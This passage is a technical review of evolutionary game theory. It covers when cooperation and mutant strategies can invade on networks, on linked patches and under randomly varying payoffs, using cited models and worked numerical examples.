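The formula depends only on $N$ and $k$, not on the network's loops. In the donation game, a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from itself and from each neighbour, so comparing payoffs between individuals requires only the probability that two individuals play the same strategy. In a general game, the payoff also depends on combinations of strategies, so the comparison involves three individuals at a time, and pair approximation can only estimate the probabilities for these triples.

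The exact condition adds a correction for population size. With $N=100$, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 4.26 for $k=4$, 12.25 for $k=10$ and 32.7 for $k=20$. For $k \ge 50$, no benefit is large enough, because a cooperator's help reaches too many of its competitors. With $N=10{,}000$ and $k=4$, the threshold falls to 4.002.

*Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) covers any initial arrangement of cooperators and defectors, not only a single cooperator. For death-birth updating, it gives an explicit threshold for each arrangement. Starting with more cooperators can raise or lower this threshold, depending on the network and their positions. Under birth-death updating, no arrangement helps cooperators.

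### What mathematicians have proved

The separation into fast clustering and slow selection is a heuristic argument, and the probabilist Yu-Ting Chen has made much of it rigorous. Chen (2020), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proves that with death-birth updating the shares of the strategies follow a replicator equation as the population grows, provided that

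$$\frac1N\ll w\ll1.$$

If $w$ is as small as $1/N$, chance is as strong as selection and the shares wander at random. If $w$ isn't small, selection acts before the clusters have settled. Ohtsuki and Nowak also required $Nw\gg1$ for their equation in a finite population. The running example, with $N=100$ and $w=0.1$, lies between these limits, but only a factor of ten from each.

Chen's theorem covers many networks that are neither regular nor tree-like, but the coefficients of the equation are less explicit. They depend on how soon the *ancestral lines* of nearby individuals meet. An individual's ancestral line runs back to the neighbour it got its strategy from, then to the neighbour that one got it from, and so on. If two lines meet, the two individuals inherited the same strategy. For the prisoner's dilemma on large random regular networks, the results match the formulas with $k$. For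 general payoffs on such networks, Chen's method does not recover Ohtsuki and Nowak's explicit equation.

Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, also traces ancestral lines backward in time, here on infinite lattices in three or more dimensions. Strategy frequencies again follow the replicator equation of a modified game, with an added term for their spread through space. The modification depends on the effective number of neighbours and on two probabilities of ancestral lines meeting. These probabilities account for the lattice's loops, which $1/(k-1)$ leaves out.

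*The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, a review by Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), compares pair approximation with this exact approach, known as coalescent theory. In public goods games, where a player shares pots with its neighbours' neighbours, the exact threshold includes a measure of how many triangles the network has, which the pair-approximation threshold lacks. The exact method is computationally demanding because it requires solving for the meeting times of all pairs of individuals, which involves a matrix of size $N^2\times N^2$. According to Wang and colleagues, a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 individuals, and the largest population handled by this method in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000.

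Neither method describes strong selection well. The review illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma on a 100 by 100 lattice with death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern resembles random drift and soon becomes uniform. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexist in a fluctuating pattern, which a fixation probability does not capture.

### Finite networks and two kinds of mutant

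The results above each concern one mutant strategy. In October 2026, Dubey and Chakraborty applied pair approximation with birth-death updating to finite random regular networks with two mutant types present at once. A resident must pass the same two tests as in the well-mixed case, invasion resistance and replacement resistance, against each mutant type. Dubey and Chakraborty test for invasion by comparing average fitness over the whole network.

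With a single mutant their conditions become, in the notation used here,

$$N\big[(k-1)a-(k-2)c-d\big]+(k-2)(b+c-a-d)>0,$$
$$N\big[(k+1)(b-d)+(2k-1)(a-c)\big]+(k-2)(b+c-a-d)>0.$$

The second inequality, for replacement, agrees with the result of Ohtsuki and colleagues when $N$ is large, and becomes the one-third law when $k$ is also large. For a given game and $N$, it can reverse at some value of $k$, which Dubey and Chakraborty call a critical degree. With payoffs $(2,0,1,1.5)$ and $N=100$, selection opposes replacement in a well-mixed population, since mutants have to reach 40% before they do better than residents. On the network, selection favours replacement for $k\le5$ and opposes it for $k\ge6$, with the critical degree at about 5.2.

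The first inequality is a different test from the one that Ohtsuki and Nowak use, and the two don't converge as $N$ grows. In the donation game with defectors as residents, the first inequality reduces to $v/s<k-1$, so the defectors fail it when $k=4$, $v=5$ and $s=1$. The average cooperator has $4/3$ cooperating neighbours and earns 2.67, while the average defector is far from any cooperator and earns almost nothing. Yet the cooperators decline under birth-death updating, because a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns 5 at the boundary, where strategies replace one another.

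Comparing average payoffs works in a well-mixed population because everyone competes with everyone. On a network, the payoffs at the boundary decide whether a few newcomers spread, so Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition is the better test of invasion. Dubey and Chakraborty's conditions also assign a mutant the neighbours it would have after clustering. A single mutant has no mutant neighbours, so even with one mutant their formula describes an average over later stages of the invasion.

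With two mutant types, there are four critical degrees, one for each type in each of the two tests. Dubey and Chakraborty calculated them for three games, with $N$ from 11 to 200 and $k$ from 3 to $N-1$. They used ten mutants, with one type making up either 10% or 90% of them.

- In a coordination game with three strategies, each uniform state is stable in an infinite well-mixed population. On a network of low degree only the strategy that earns most against itself remains stable. They suggest that a cluster of people with few contacts could in this way overturn an established convention.
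- In a rock-paper-scissors game where one strategy earns more against itself than the other two do, no uniform state is stable without a network. On a sufficiently sparse network that strategy resists both others.
- In the hawk-dove game with a third strategy, Bourgeois, which fights for what it owns and yields otherwise, Bourgeois is stable in a well-mixed population if fighting costs more than the prize is worth. Below a critical degree it loses this protection.

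The split of mutants between the two types affects the conditions only through terms proportional to the number of mutants divided by $N$. The correction is modest for ten mutants among 200 individuals, but ten among 11 leave only one resident, so it no longer makes sense to speak of resistance to rare mutants.

These results assume that selection is weak enough to have only a small effect on the fixation probabilities. This requires a small $Nw$, whereas the deterministic equation on a network requires a large one. The results also assume that no further mutants arrive during the process and that the two types are present at the same moment, although in practice the second would often appear while the first was still rare. Finally, the network must be locally tree-like, with few triangles. This is plausible when each of 200 individuals has a few neighbours, but not in a small network where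 each individual is connected to half of the others.

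## Networks whose nodes differ

On a regular network one can follow an invasion by counting mutants. If some individuals have many more neighbours than others, it matters which of them the mutants are, and the test needs one variable per individual. Let $p_i$ be the probability that node $i$ holds the mutant strategy. (In the master equation, $p_i$ was the probability of having $i$ mutants.)

### One equation per node

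Start with the Fermi rule at $w=0$, where an individual copies its role model half the time whatever they earn. Node $i$ has $k_i$ neighbours and picks each as its role model with probability $1/k_i$. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ picks $j$. The table of these numbers is the random-walk matrix, because $P_{ij}$ is also the probability that a walker at $i$ steps to $j$. If each individual updates once on average per unit of time, then

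$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\frac{1-\mu}{2}\Big(\sum_j P_{ij}\,p_j-p_i\Big)+\mu(1-2p_i).$$

This equation needs no closure. Node $i$ gains the mutant strategy if $j$ has it and $i$ doesn't, and loses it if $i$ has it and $j$ doesn't. The probability of the first case minus that of the second is $p_j-p_i$, however strongly the two nodes are correlated.

The equation is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere:

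$$J=\frac{1-\mu}{2}(P-I)-2\mu I.$$

Each row of $P$ sums to 1, so $P$ has the eigenvalue 1, and on a connected network every other eigenvalue is smaller. The leading eigenvalue of $J$ is therefore $-2\mu$ on every connected network. As in the well-mixed population, this is not evidence that the residents resist invasion.

The left eigenvector that goes with this eigenvalue is proportional to degree. It gives each node a weight

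$$r_i=\frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j},$$

and the weighted share of mutants, $X=\sum_i r_ip_i$, obeys $dX/dt=\mu(1-2X)$. Without mutation, $X$ stays constant on average. The plain share of mutants does not.

In a star network with one hub and five leaves, each leaf is linked only to the hub. The degrees add up to 10, so the hub has weight 0.5 and each leaf 0.1. If the hub is the only mutant and there is no mutation, the expected number of mutants is $3-2e^{-t}$, which more than doubles within one unit of time and approaches 3, although neither type has an advantage. If the only mutant is a leaf, the expected number falls from 1 towards 0.6. An invasion test that counts mutants would therefore wrongly indicate selection for the mutant in the first case and against it in the second.

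Without mutation or selection, one strategy eventually takes over, and since $X$ is constant on average, a mutant's chance of taking over equals its weight. This chance is $1/2$ for a mutant at the hub and $1/10$ for a mutant at a leaf. The average over the six positions is $1/6$, the usual neutral value $1/N$. The hub of a star of 100 individuals also has weight 0.5, so a mutant there has an even chance of taking over the whole population.

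The five-leaf star makes a good check on a program. With $\mu=0.001$ the eigenvalues of $J$ should be $-0.002$, $-0.5015$ (four times) and $-1.001$. The weights also expose a common mistake, which is to choose the two individuals in the wrong order:

| How the program picks a pair | Weight of the hub | Weight of each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| a random individual, who may copy a random neighbour | 0.5 | 0.1 |
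| a random individual, whom a random neighbour may copy | 0.038 | 0.192 |
| a random link, then a random direction | 0.167 | 0.167 |

On a regular network all three schemes give equal weights, so a test on a lattice won't reveal the error.

### Adding weak selection

When payoffs affect the dynamics, the $p_i$ are not enough to describe them, because the payoff from an interaction between two neighbours depends on the strategies of both. The simplest remedy is to treat neighbours' strategies as independent. With no mutation and averaged payoffs, perturbing the leading eigenvalue then gives a growth rate of $-\frac w2(s+v/\bar k)$ for rare cooperators, where $\bar k$ is the average degree. If every node has four neighbours, and $w=0.1$, $s=1$ and $v=3$, the growth rate is $-0.088$. The pair approximation, which allows for clusters, gave $-0.033$.

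Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) showed how to include the correlations exactly in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*. They start from the neutral process, in which the weighted share $X$ has no tendency to rise or fall, and treat selection as a small disturbance. The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the average rate at which selection changes $X$ in a given arrangement of strategies, to first order in $w$. Under death-birth updating it is a weighted sum, over all cooperators, of the cooperator's payoff minus the average payoff two steps away.
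2. Add up this rate over the whole life of one mutant's lineage, using the arrangements that the *neutral* process would produce. To first order, the effect of selection on the arrangements themselves drops out.
3. Express the result in the meeting times of ancestral lines, which solve a set of linear equations, one for each pair of nodes.

Let $t_n$ be the average meeting time for two individuals at the ends of a random walk of $n$ steps, starting from a node chosen with probability $r_i$. In the donation game with averaged payoffs and death-birth updating, a cooperator's fixation probability exceeds $1/N$ if

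$$v\,(t_3-t_1)>s\,t_2 .$$

On the five-leaf star, $t_1=7/3$, $t_2=4/3$ and $t_3=7/3$. The left-hand side is zero, so no benefit is large enough. The same is true of every star, because a walk with an odd number of steps always leads from the hub to a leaf or from a leaf to the hub. When a leaf dies, the hub's offspring fills the site whatever the hub earns. When the hub dies, the leaves compete for its place, and since all of them received the same from the hub, a cooperating leaf earns $s$ less than a defecting one.

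The same calculation works for the running example's Fermi rule, which compares immediate neighbours. The condition becomes $v(t_2-t_1)>s\,t_1$. But $t_2=t_1-1$ on every network in which nobody is its own neighbour, so the left-hand side is $-v$. To first order,

$$\rho_C\approx\frac1N-\frac{w}{2N}\,(s\,t_1+v).$$

With averaged payoffs and weak selection, selection does not favour a cooperator on any network under the Fermi rule. On the five-leaf star with $w=0.01$, $s=1$ and $v=3$, the fixation probability drops from 0.1667 to 0.1622. On a regular network, $t_1$ is $N-1$, and the formula gives the same value as for a well-mixed population.

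With death-birth updating, the required $v/s$ depends strongly on the shape of the network. Joining two large stars by their hubs lowers it from infinity to 2.5, and joining them by two leaves lowers it to 3. If the hubs of many stars are all linked to one another, the threshold approaches 1.5, below the average degree of 2. So the rule $v/s>k$ does not hold with the average degree in place of $k$. The degrees alone don't determine the threshold either, since Allen and colleagues found pairs of six-node networks with identical lists of degrees and different thresholds.

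They also computed thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 nodes. In 71% of these, selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough, and the threshold is always above the average degree. In the rest, the threshold is negative, meaning that selection favours spite instead. Strong ties between pairs help cooperators most. If everyone interacts far more with one partner than with anyone else, the threshold can come arbitrarily close to 1.

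These results are exact only in the limit of weak selection. In simulations with 100 nodes, they remained accurate when cooperating reduced an individual's reproductive rate by 2.5%. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient general method exists for arbitrary selection strength unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

### Accumulated or averaged payoffs

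On a regular network, adding up payoffs instead of averaging them only raises the effective selection intensity. On other networks it changes the game, because a hub's total gains and losses are far larger than a leaf's.

The star shows how much can depend on this. With accumulated payoffs, the Fermi rule and weak selection, the method above gives, for a star with $n$ leaves,

$$\frac vs>\frac{(3n-1)(n+1)}{n^2-6n+1}.$$

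For five leaves the denominator is negative, and selection never favours cooperators. With six leaves the threshold is 119, with ten it is 7.8, and with 99 it is 3.2. With averaged payoffs there was no threshold at any size. A cooperating hub turns its leaves into cooperators and then collects a benefit from each of them, while a defecting hub ends up among defectors and earns nothing. (The approximation holds only if $w$ times the hub's total payoff is small. In a star of 100 that requires $w$ far below 0.1.)

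Cooperation still fails on the star under death-birth updating when payoffs are accumulated, because the argument about dying leaves and hubs doesn't depend on the size of the hub's payoff.

Accumulated payoffs don't always help cooperators on networks with hubs. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (Su, McAvoy and Plotkin, 2023) combines such payoffs with a copying rule equivalent to death-birth updating, on a network where a single link joins a star to a group in which everyone is connected to everyone. With 17 or more individuals, selection opposes cooperation on this network however large the benefit, and in large populations it favours spite. If the two halves keep swapping structures, selection favours cooperation once $v/s$ exceeds about 7. This threshold is for swaps that happen after each individual has updated once on average.

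The right convention depends on what the links represent. Adding up payoffs makes sense if each interaction provides a separate benefit, such as food. Averaging them makes more sense if an individual has a fixed amount of time to divide among its neighbours, or if maintaining links uses up resources.

### Mutation on networks

Mutation breaks up clusters, because two neighbours reliably share a strategy only if no mutation has occurred since their ancestral lines met. Allen and colleagues extend their condition to any mutation rate by replacing meeting times with the probability that no such mutation has occurred. On a very large random regular network with $k=4$ and death-birth updating, the extended condition puts the threshold for $v/s$ at 4.02 for $\mu=0.001$, 4.16 for $\mu=0.01$ and 5.7 for $\mu=0.1$, compared with 4 when mutation is vanishingly rare. The running example's mutation rate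 therefore barely changes the threshold, although a rate of 0.1 raises it considerably.

Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2018), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, studied strong selection, which this theory doesn't cover. They cite earlier analyses, including Allen, Traulsen, Tarnita and Nowak (2012), which found that mutation harms cooperation by diluting clusters under weak selection on networks whose nodes have equal degrees. Their tool, the average gradient of selection, is an empirical version of the drift $T^+-T^-$. At each step of a simulation, they compute the probability that the number of cooperators rises minus the probability that it falls. They then average this difference over time and over many runs for each starting number of cooperators, and treat the points where the average crosses zero as rest points.

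They used the Fermi rule on networks of about 1,000 individuals with four neighbours on average. Their prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with $v-s=1$. The table gives the long-run share of cooperators with accumulated payoffs.

| Network | $s$ and $w$ | No mutation | Mutation rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| random regular | 0.005 and 10 | 58% | 41% |
| square lattice | 0.005 and 10 | 55% | 28% |
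| scale-free | 0.25 and 0.1 | 0% or 100% | 14% predicted, about 48% simulated |

Cooperators survive on the regular networks because the benefit is 200 times the cost and selection is strong, but they still die out when there are only a few of them among defectors. On the random regular network without mutation, they spread to 58% of the population once they exceed about 4%. Averaging the payoffs changes little there, with 60% cooperators without mutation and 44% with it.

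A scale-free network has a few hubs with very many links and many nodes with few. Without mutation, both uniform states resist small invasions on it, and the boundary between them is at 40% cooperators. At a mutation rate of 0.01, neither stable state exists, and the only rest point is one where cooperators and defectors coexist. Universal defection vanished in the same way in the game against tit-for-tat. Hubs may make a population sensitive to mutation because nodes are weighted by degree. In a network with 4,000 link ends, a random change of strategy at a hub with 100 links moves the weighted share by 0.025, as much as changes at 25 nodes would if all nodes had equal weight.

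Ichinose and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to mutation. However, cost and selection intensity also differ between the networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network structure. Their tool is also less reliable on scale-free networks because it ignores whether the cooperators sit on the hubs. Starting from 20% cooperators without mutation, it predicts that cooperators die out, but they took over in 93 of 500 runs. The average share over the 500 runs was 18.6%, although no run ended at that share. The simulated 48% is also an average over runs, so by itself it doesn't show that the population settles at an even mix.

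At the other extreme, individuals may change strategy mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with the game. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, call this frequent exogenous forcing. They expand around a population of independent individuals, so that the influence of neighbours becomes the small parameter. Take cooperators as the mutants, and let $K$ be the mean of two numbers, the average degree and the average degree of a random individual's neighbours. For the Fermi rule with accumulated payoffs and weak selection, cooperators make up more than half of the population if

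$$(K-1)(d-a)>(K+1)(b-c).$$

The network affects the condition only through $K$. The five-leaf star has $K=3$, the same as a regular network where each node has three neighbours. Hubs raise $K$, which relaxes the condition, but never enough to help in a prisoner's dilemma, where $b-c$ always exceeds $d-a$. In the donation game, the condition reduces to $-Ks>v$.

When mutation is rare, the answer can be the opposite. On the star with 99 leaves, selection favours cooperators if mutation is rare and $v/s$ exceeds 3.2, but defectors if individuals mostly change at random. The rule and payoffs are the same in both cases, and mutation favours neither strategy. Mittal and colleagues found such reversals in simulations of networks with unequal degrees, at both weak and strong selection. More links per individual also helped cooperators when random change was frequent but usually hurt them when it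 was rare. A network that promotes cooperation in the rare-mutation limit may therefore not promote it among people who often experiment.

### When nodes do not copy each other

All these models let a strategy travel along links. A different line of work keeps the network for the games and drops the copying. Dario Madeo and Chiara Mocenni developed this "replicator equation on graphs", in which each node is a small population of its own, or one player with a mixed strategy. Let $x_i$ be the share of mutants *within* node $i$. The node plays against its neighbours, and whichever strategy earns more there grows inside the node:

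$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i(1-x_i)\sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i}\big[(c-a)(1-x_j)+(d-b)\,x_j\big].$$

*A New Mathematical Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players* (2013) shows that its network model becomes the ordinary replicator equation if payoffs are averages and all nodes have the same payoff matrix and start from the same mix of strategies.

The effect of node $j$ on node $i$ enters the Jacobian with a factor $x_i(1-x_i)$. In a pure state, where every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, this factor is zero and the Jacobian is diagonal. If all nodes play the resident strategy, the eigenvalues are

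$$\lambda_i=k_i\,(c-a).$$

A node with more links reacts faster, but the growth rate still has the sign of $c-a$, as in the well-mixed population. In the donation game on the five-leaf star with $s=1$, a few cooperators die out at rate 5 in the hub and at rate 1 in each leaf, whatever $v$ is. Moraes (2021), in *A Note on the Pure Nash Equilibria for Evolutionary Games on Networks*, proves the general statement. On any network, both uniform states are strict Nash equilibria in a coordination game, and neither is in games where each strategy does best against the other. Playing against neighbours can't protect a cluster here, because no cluster forms.

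The network does determine which other pure states are stable. On a star, a leaf must match the hub in a coordination game, so only the two uniform states are Nash equilibria. In the snowdrift game, each leaf must do the opposite of the hub, which leaves two stable states, one where only the hub cooperates and one where only the hub defects. In one of Moraes's examples, rules of this kind reduce 262,144 pure states to 16 candidates, of which 8 are strict Nash equilibria.

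Mocenni, Moraes and Santos (2026), in *On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States*, prove that with two strategies, a state in which some nodes are pure and others mixed is never asymptotically stable, meaning that small disturbances do not all die away. The proof needs only the mixed nodes. At a rest point, a mixed node earns the same from both strategies, and this remains true after a small change in its own mix alone, so its diagonal entry in the Jacobian is zero. The eigenvalues for the mixed nodes therefore sum to zero, so either at least one has a positive real part or all have a real part of zero.

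A chain of three nodes illustrates both cases. In one example, the middle node and one end node mix the two strategies equally, while the other end node plays a pure strategy. The eigenvalues are $-0.71$, 0 and $+0.71$, so the state is unstable. In another, the two end nodes play opposite pure strategies, and every node earns 1 for matching a neighbour and 0 otherwise. The middle node then earns the same from either strategy, so every mix it plays is a rest point.

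In a well-mixed population, by contrast, the hawk-dove game has a stable mixture. Hawks meet other hawks, so an increase in hawks lowers their own payoff. A node on the network does not play against itself, so this effect is absent. If a node becomes slightly more hawkish, its neighbours become more dovish, which rewards it for becoming more hawkish still. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) likewise finds that in these two-strategy games the eigenvalues are real, the population cannot cycle, and its path ends at a rest point on the boundary.

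The Jacobian is diagonal because players look only at their own options. Sorrentino and Mecholsky (2011), in *Stability of strategies in payoff-driven evolutionary games on networks*, model players who compare their payoffs with their neighbours' and adjust how often they cooperate. The stability of mixed states then depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the network, $v$ and $s$. Players typically end up at pure strategies when links are sparse, when degrees are very unequal and, surprisingly, when the benefit of cooperation is high.

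Nodes may also differ in their payoffs. The eigenvalue of node $i$ then becomes $k_i(c_i-a_i)$, so a single node that prefers the mutant strategy makes the uniform state unstable. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, study players with arbitrary individual payoffs who switch to their current best response. Some prefer to match their neighbours and others to differ from them. Large, sparse random networks of such players almost surely have no pure Nash equilibrium. Many links between the two kinds of player can keep the population oscillating.

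### Populations spread over linked patches

A node can also stand for a patch that holds many individuals, with links as routes to other patches. The game is well-mixed within each patch, and the network affects only movement. Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks*, ask when such a population can remain *evenly spread*, with the same numbers of cooperators and defectors in every patch.

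With two types and 100 patches the Jacobian has 200 rows, but it has a regular structure. Let $G$ be the $2\times2$ Jacobian of the game in an isolated patch, and let $E$ describe how the numbers leaving a patch respond to the numbers in it. The Laplacian of the network is the matrix with each patch's total link strength on the diagonal and minus the link strengths elsewhere. Its eigenvalues $\ell$ measure how strongly the links even out different patterns across the patches. The pattern in which all patches change together always has $\ell=0$. Any disturbance is a sum of such patterns, each of which evolves independently of the rest, so the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian are those of

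$$G-\ell E,$$

taken over all Laplacian eigenvalues $\ell$. The largest real part, as a function of $\ell$, is the *master stability function*. One computes it once for a given game and movement rule. For any network it then remains only to check whether a Laplacian eigenvalue falls where the function is positive.

Their example is a snowdrift game. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 0.2 each. When the types meet, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector 5. Payoffs are birth rates, and deaths increase with crowding. Defectors leave a patch at a constant rate, while cooperators leave after a defector has cheated them three times in a row. An isolated patch settles at 47% cooperators, and there

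$$G=\begin{pmatrix}-0.92&-1.4\\0.028&-2.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad E=\begin{pmatrix}-0.06&0.19\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The important entry is $-0.06$. It means that if a patch gains a few cooperators, *fewer* cooperators leave it in total, because they now meet fewer defectors. The game alone would damp out the increase. As $\ell$ grows, movement counts for more relative to the game, and at $\ell=15.13$ the master stability function becomes positive.

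Two patches with a link of strength $\delta$ have $\ell=0$ and $\ell=2\delta$, so the even state becomes unstable at $\delta=7.56$. Above that value, cooperators gather in one patch, where they are the majority, and largely abandon the other. A star in which one patch is linked to five others at strength $\delta$ has a largest eigenvalue of $\ell=6\delta$, so its even state becomes unstable at $\delta=2.5$. Adding links can't lower the largest eigenvalue, so any network that contains an unstable star or an unstable link is also unstable. For example, a network is unstable if one patch has 15 links of strength 1. The even state is stable if no patch has a total link strength above 7.56.

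Cooperators do better here if they are slow to leave. With these payoffs, the critical entry of $E$ is positive for cooperators who leave after being cheated once or twice in a row, so the even state is stable on every network. Havens can form only if cooperators wait until they have been cheated at least three times in a row. Fahimipour and colleagues compared about 20 million steady states with different payoffs and found that when cooperators were more forgiving, weaker links were consistently enough to destabilize the even state. In simulations of 1,000 networks with 100 patches, havens formed in well-connected patches but not reliably in the most central ones.

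The method also tests for invasion. When a few cooperators enter a network whose patches contain only defectors, their growth rate is their payoff against defectors minus the defectors' payoff against each other, minus $\ell$. This rate is largest at $\ell=0$, which every network has. In the example it is $2-0.2=1.8$, the same as in an isolated patch, so linking the patches changes neither whether rare cooperators can invade nor how fast they grow. In a prisoner's dilemma this growth rate is negative. Such a game also has no stable mixture within a patch, so havens can't form by this route.

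## When payoffs also vary at random

So far the payoffs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have been fixed. Suppose instead that a shock changes them for everybody at once, as a dry summer does for every plant in a valley. Running the linear test on payoffs averaged over wet and dry years can then give the wrong answer.

Suppose a resident annual plant leaves one surviving offspring every year, while a mutant leaves 1.5 in a wet year and 0.6 in a dry one, and both kinds of year are equally likely. The mutants average 1.05, so $c-a=+0.05$ in the average game and the test predicts an invasion. But growth multiplies from year to year. One wet and one dry year together multiply the number of mutants by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so after fifty of each only 0.5% of their starting number is left. The expected number after 100 years is still 131 times the starting number, because a few histories with many more wet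 years than dry ones raise the average. In 86% of histories the mutants end up fewer than they began.

Logarithms turn these products into sums, so the long-run growth rate is the mean logarithm of relative fitness. Here that is $\frac12(\ln1.5+\ln0.6)=-0.053$, so the mutants decline relative to residents by about 5% a year. The mean ratio would imply that each type outgrows the other, because it is 1.05 for mutants relative to residents and 1.17 for residents relative to mutants.

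### The invasion exponent

Let payoffs be numbers of offspring, let the whole population be replaced at once in each generation, and let chance draw the game afresh each time. The *invasion exponent* of a rare mutant is then

$$Q=\mathrm E\Big[\ln\frac ca\Big],$$

where $\mathrm E$ is the average over environments. In a fixed game $Q$ has the sign of $c-a$. If $Q$ is negative, a small group of mutants most likely dies out, with a share that falls like $e^{Qt}$. If it is positive, the mutants are certain to reach some small threshold share, though they need not take over.

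"Most likely" needs a definition, since a run of wet years can wipe out any group. A resident is *stochastically evolutionarily stable* if, against every other strategy, the chance that the mutants stay below a given small share and vanish can be made as close to 1 as we like by starting with few enough of them. In the plant example, suppose the mutants' relative fitness doesn't depend on how common they are. If they start at 1% of the population, they have a 24–30% chance of ever exceeding 10%. If they start at 0.01%, the chance is below 3%.

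*Noise-induced stochastic Nash equilibrium* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2023) defines the matching equilibrium: no strategy has a higher mean log payoff against the residents than the residents have. One of its examples is a stag hunt in which hare hunters always get 4, a pair of stag hunters gets 10 each with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, and everyone gets an extra 0.01. In the average game, stag hunters resist invasion if $p$ is above 0.4. With the mean log payoff, they resist pure hare hunters only if $p$ is above 0.87, and hunters who mostly hunt stag but occasionally hunt hare can invade unless $p$ exceeds 0.998. At $p=0.9$ there are two stable populations in which every hunter mixes, hunting hare 20% of the time in one and 50% in the other. A two-strategy game with fixed payoffs has at most one evolutionarily stable mixed strategy.

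### When the exponent is zero

When an eigenvalue is zero in a fixed game, we have to examine the next term of the expansion. The same is true when payoffs vary at random, but there is one more stage. Dhaker Kroumi completed the classification in late 2026 in *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs*.

He first shows what a tie means. If the residents are at an equilibrium in Li and colleagues' sense, a mutant can have $Q=0$ only if it earns exactly what they earn against residents in practically every environment. Had the two done well in different years, a player who mixed them would have had a steadier payoff than either, and a higher mean logarithm than the resident. So $c=a$ always, and only encounters with mutants can separate the types. Three coefficients describe those encounters:

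$$H=\mathrm E\Big[\frac{b-d}{a}\Big],\qquad K=\frac12\,\mathrm E\Big[\frac{d^2-b^2}{a^2}\Big],\qquad V=\mathrm E\Big[\frac{(d-b)^2}{a^2}\Big].$$

$H$ is the residents' average advantage when both types meet mutants. When $H=0$, $K$ is positive if the mutants' payoff against mutants varies more than the residents' payoff against them. $V$ measures how much the difference between these two payoffs fluctuates.

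| Case | A few mutants | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| $Q<0$ | die out | share falls like $e^{Qt}$ |
| $Q>0$ | escape | finite average time |
| $Q=0$, $H>0$ | die out | share approaches $1/(Ht)$ |
| $Q=0$, $H<0$ | escape | finite average time |
| $Q=H=0$, $K>0$ | die out | share falls roughly like $t^{-1/2}$ |
| $Q=H=0$, $K\le0$, $V>0$ | escape | average time finite only if $K<-V$ |
| $Q=H=V=0$ | keep their share | no change |

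"Escape" means that the mutants are certain to exceed a small threshold share. "Die out" holds with a probability that approaches 1 as their starting share shrinks. The sixth row includes unstable populations whose average waiting time for an escape is infinite, so a long period without an escape is poor evidence of stability. The fifth row has the opposite problem. A tenfold fall in the mutants' share takes a hundred times as long, so an observer could easily mistake the slow decline for neutrality.

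Li and colleagues had left the fifth case open for a game in which the average payoffs are all equal. Suppose there are two strategies, and in half of the years players get 2.4 for meeting their own strategy and 1.6 for meeting the other, while in the other years it is the reverse. Every average payoff is 2, so in the average game mutants would keep whatever share they had. Residents choose between the strategies with equal chance, while mutants always play the first. Residents then earn 2 whomever they meet, and mutants earn 2 from residents but 2.4 or 1.6 from each other, depending on the year. If mutants have share $x$, a good year for them multiplies the ratio of mutants to residents by $1+0.2x$ and a bad one by $1-0.2x$, which together make $1-0.04x^2$. That is below 1, so the mutants vanish from any starting share. Here $H=0$, $K=0.02$ and $V=0.04$. The resistance comes entirely from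 the noise and is weak, since a good and a bad year together cut the ratio by 1% at $x=0.5$ and by 0.0004% at $x=0.01$.

Noise can also remove a population's resistance to invasion. In a rock-paper-scissors game from the same work, suppose a draw gives 1, a loss gives 0.1, and a win gives 2.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. Residents play all three moves equally. They are evolutionarily stable in the average game, because a win gives 1 more than a draw and a loss gives only 0.9 less. Against mutants who only play rock, residents earn 1.33 or 0.73, an average of 1.03, while the mutants always earn 1 from each other. Although residents earn more on average, the mutant's payoff divided by a resident's is 0.75 or 1.36, which averages 1.06, so $H$ is negative and the mutants escape.

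Testing only pure strategies isn't enough either. Kroumi gives a two-strategy game in which a resident that plays each strategy half the time resists both pure mutants, yet doesn't resist any mutant that plays the first strategy at least 25% but less than 50% of the time.

### Cooperators and defectors kept together by noise

The prisoner's dilemma gives a very different picture in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, a 2025 study of a large well-mixed population. Individuals have fitness $e^{w\pi}$ and replace one another one at a time, and a shared shock to the payoffs is drawn afresh before every single replacement. Write $\Delta$ for the mutants' payoff minus the residents' at the current mix. For weak selection the result is an ordinary differential equation with no randomness left in it:

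$$\frac{dx}{dt}=w\,x(1-x)\Big[\mathrm E[\Delta]+w\big(\tfrac12-x\big)\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)\Big].$$

The second term favours whichever type is in the minority. Relative fitness $e^{w\Delta}$ is a convex function of the payoff gap, so a random increase in the gap helps rare mutants more than an equal decrease hurts them.

In the donation game with defectors as residents, let the shock multiply all payoffs by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation $r$. The average gap is $-s$ and its variance $r^2s^2$. A few cooperators can then invade if

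$$r>\sqrt{\frac{2}{ws}},$$

and they settle at a share of $\frac12-1/(wr^2s)$. The benefit $v$ drops out. With $w=0.1$ and $s=1$, the threshold is 4.5. At $r=5$ cooperators settle at 10% and at $r=10$ at 40%.

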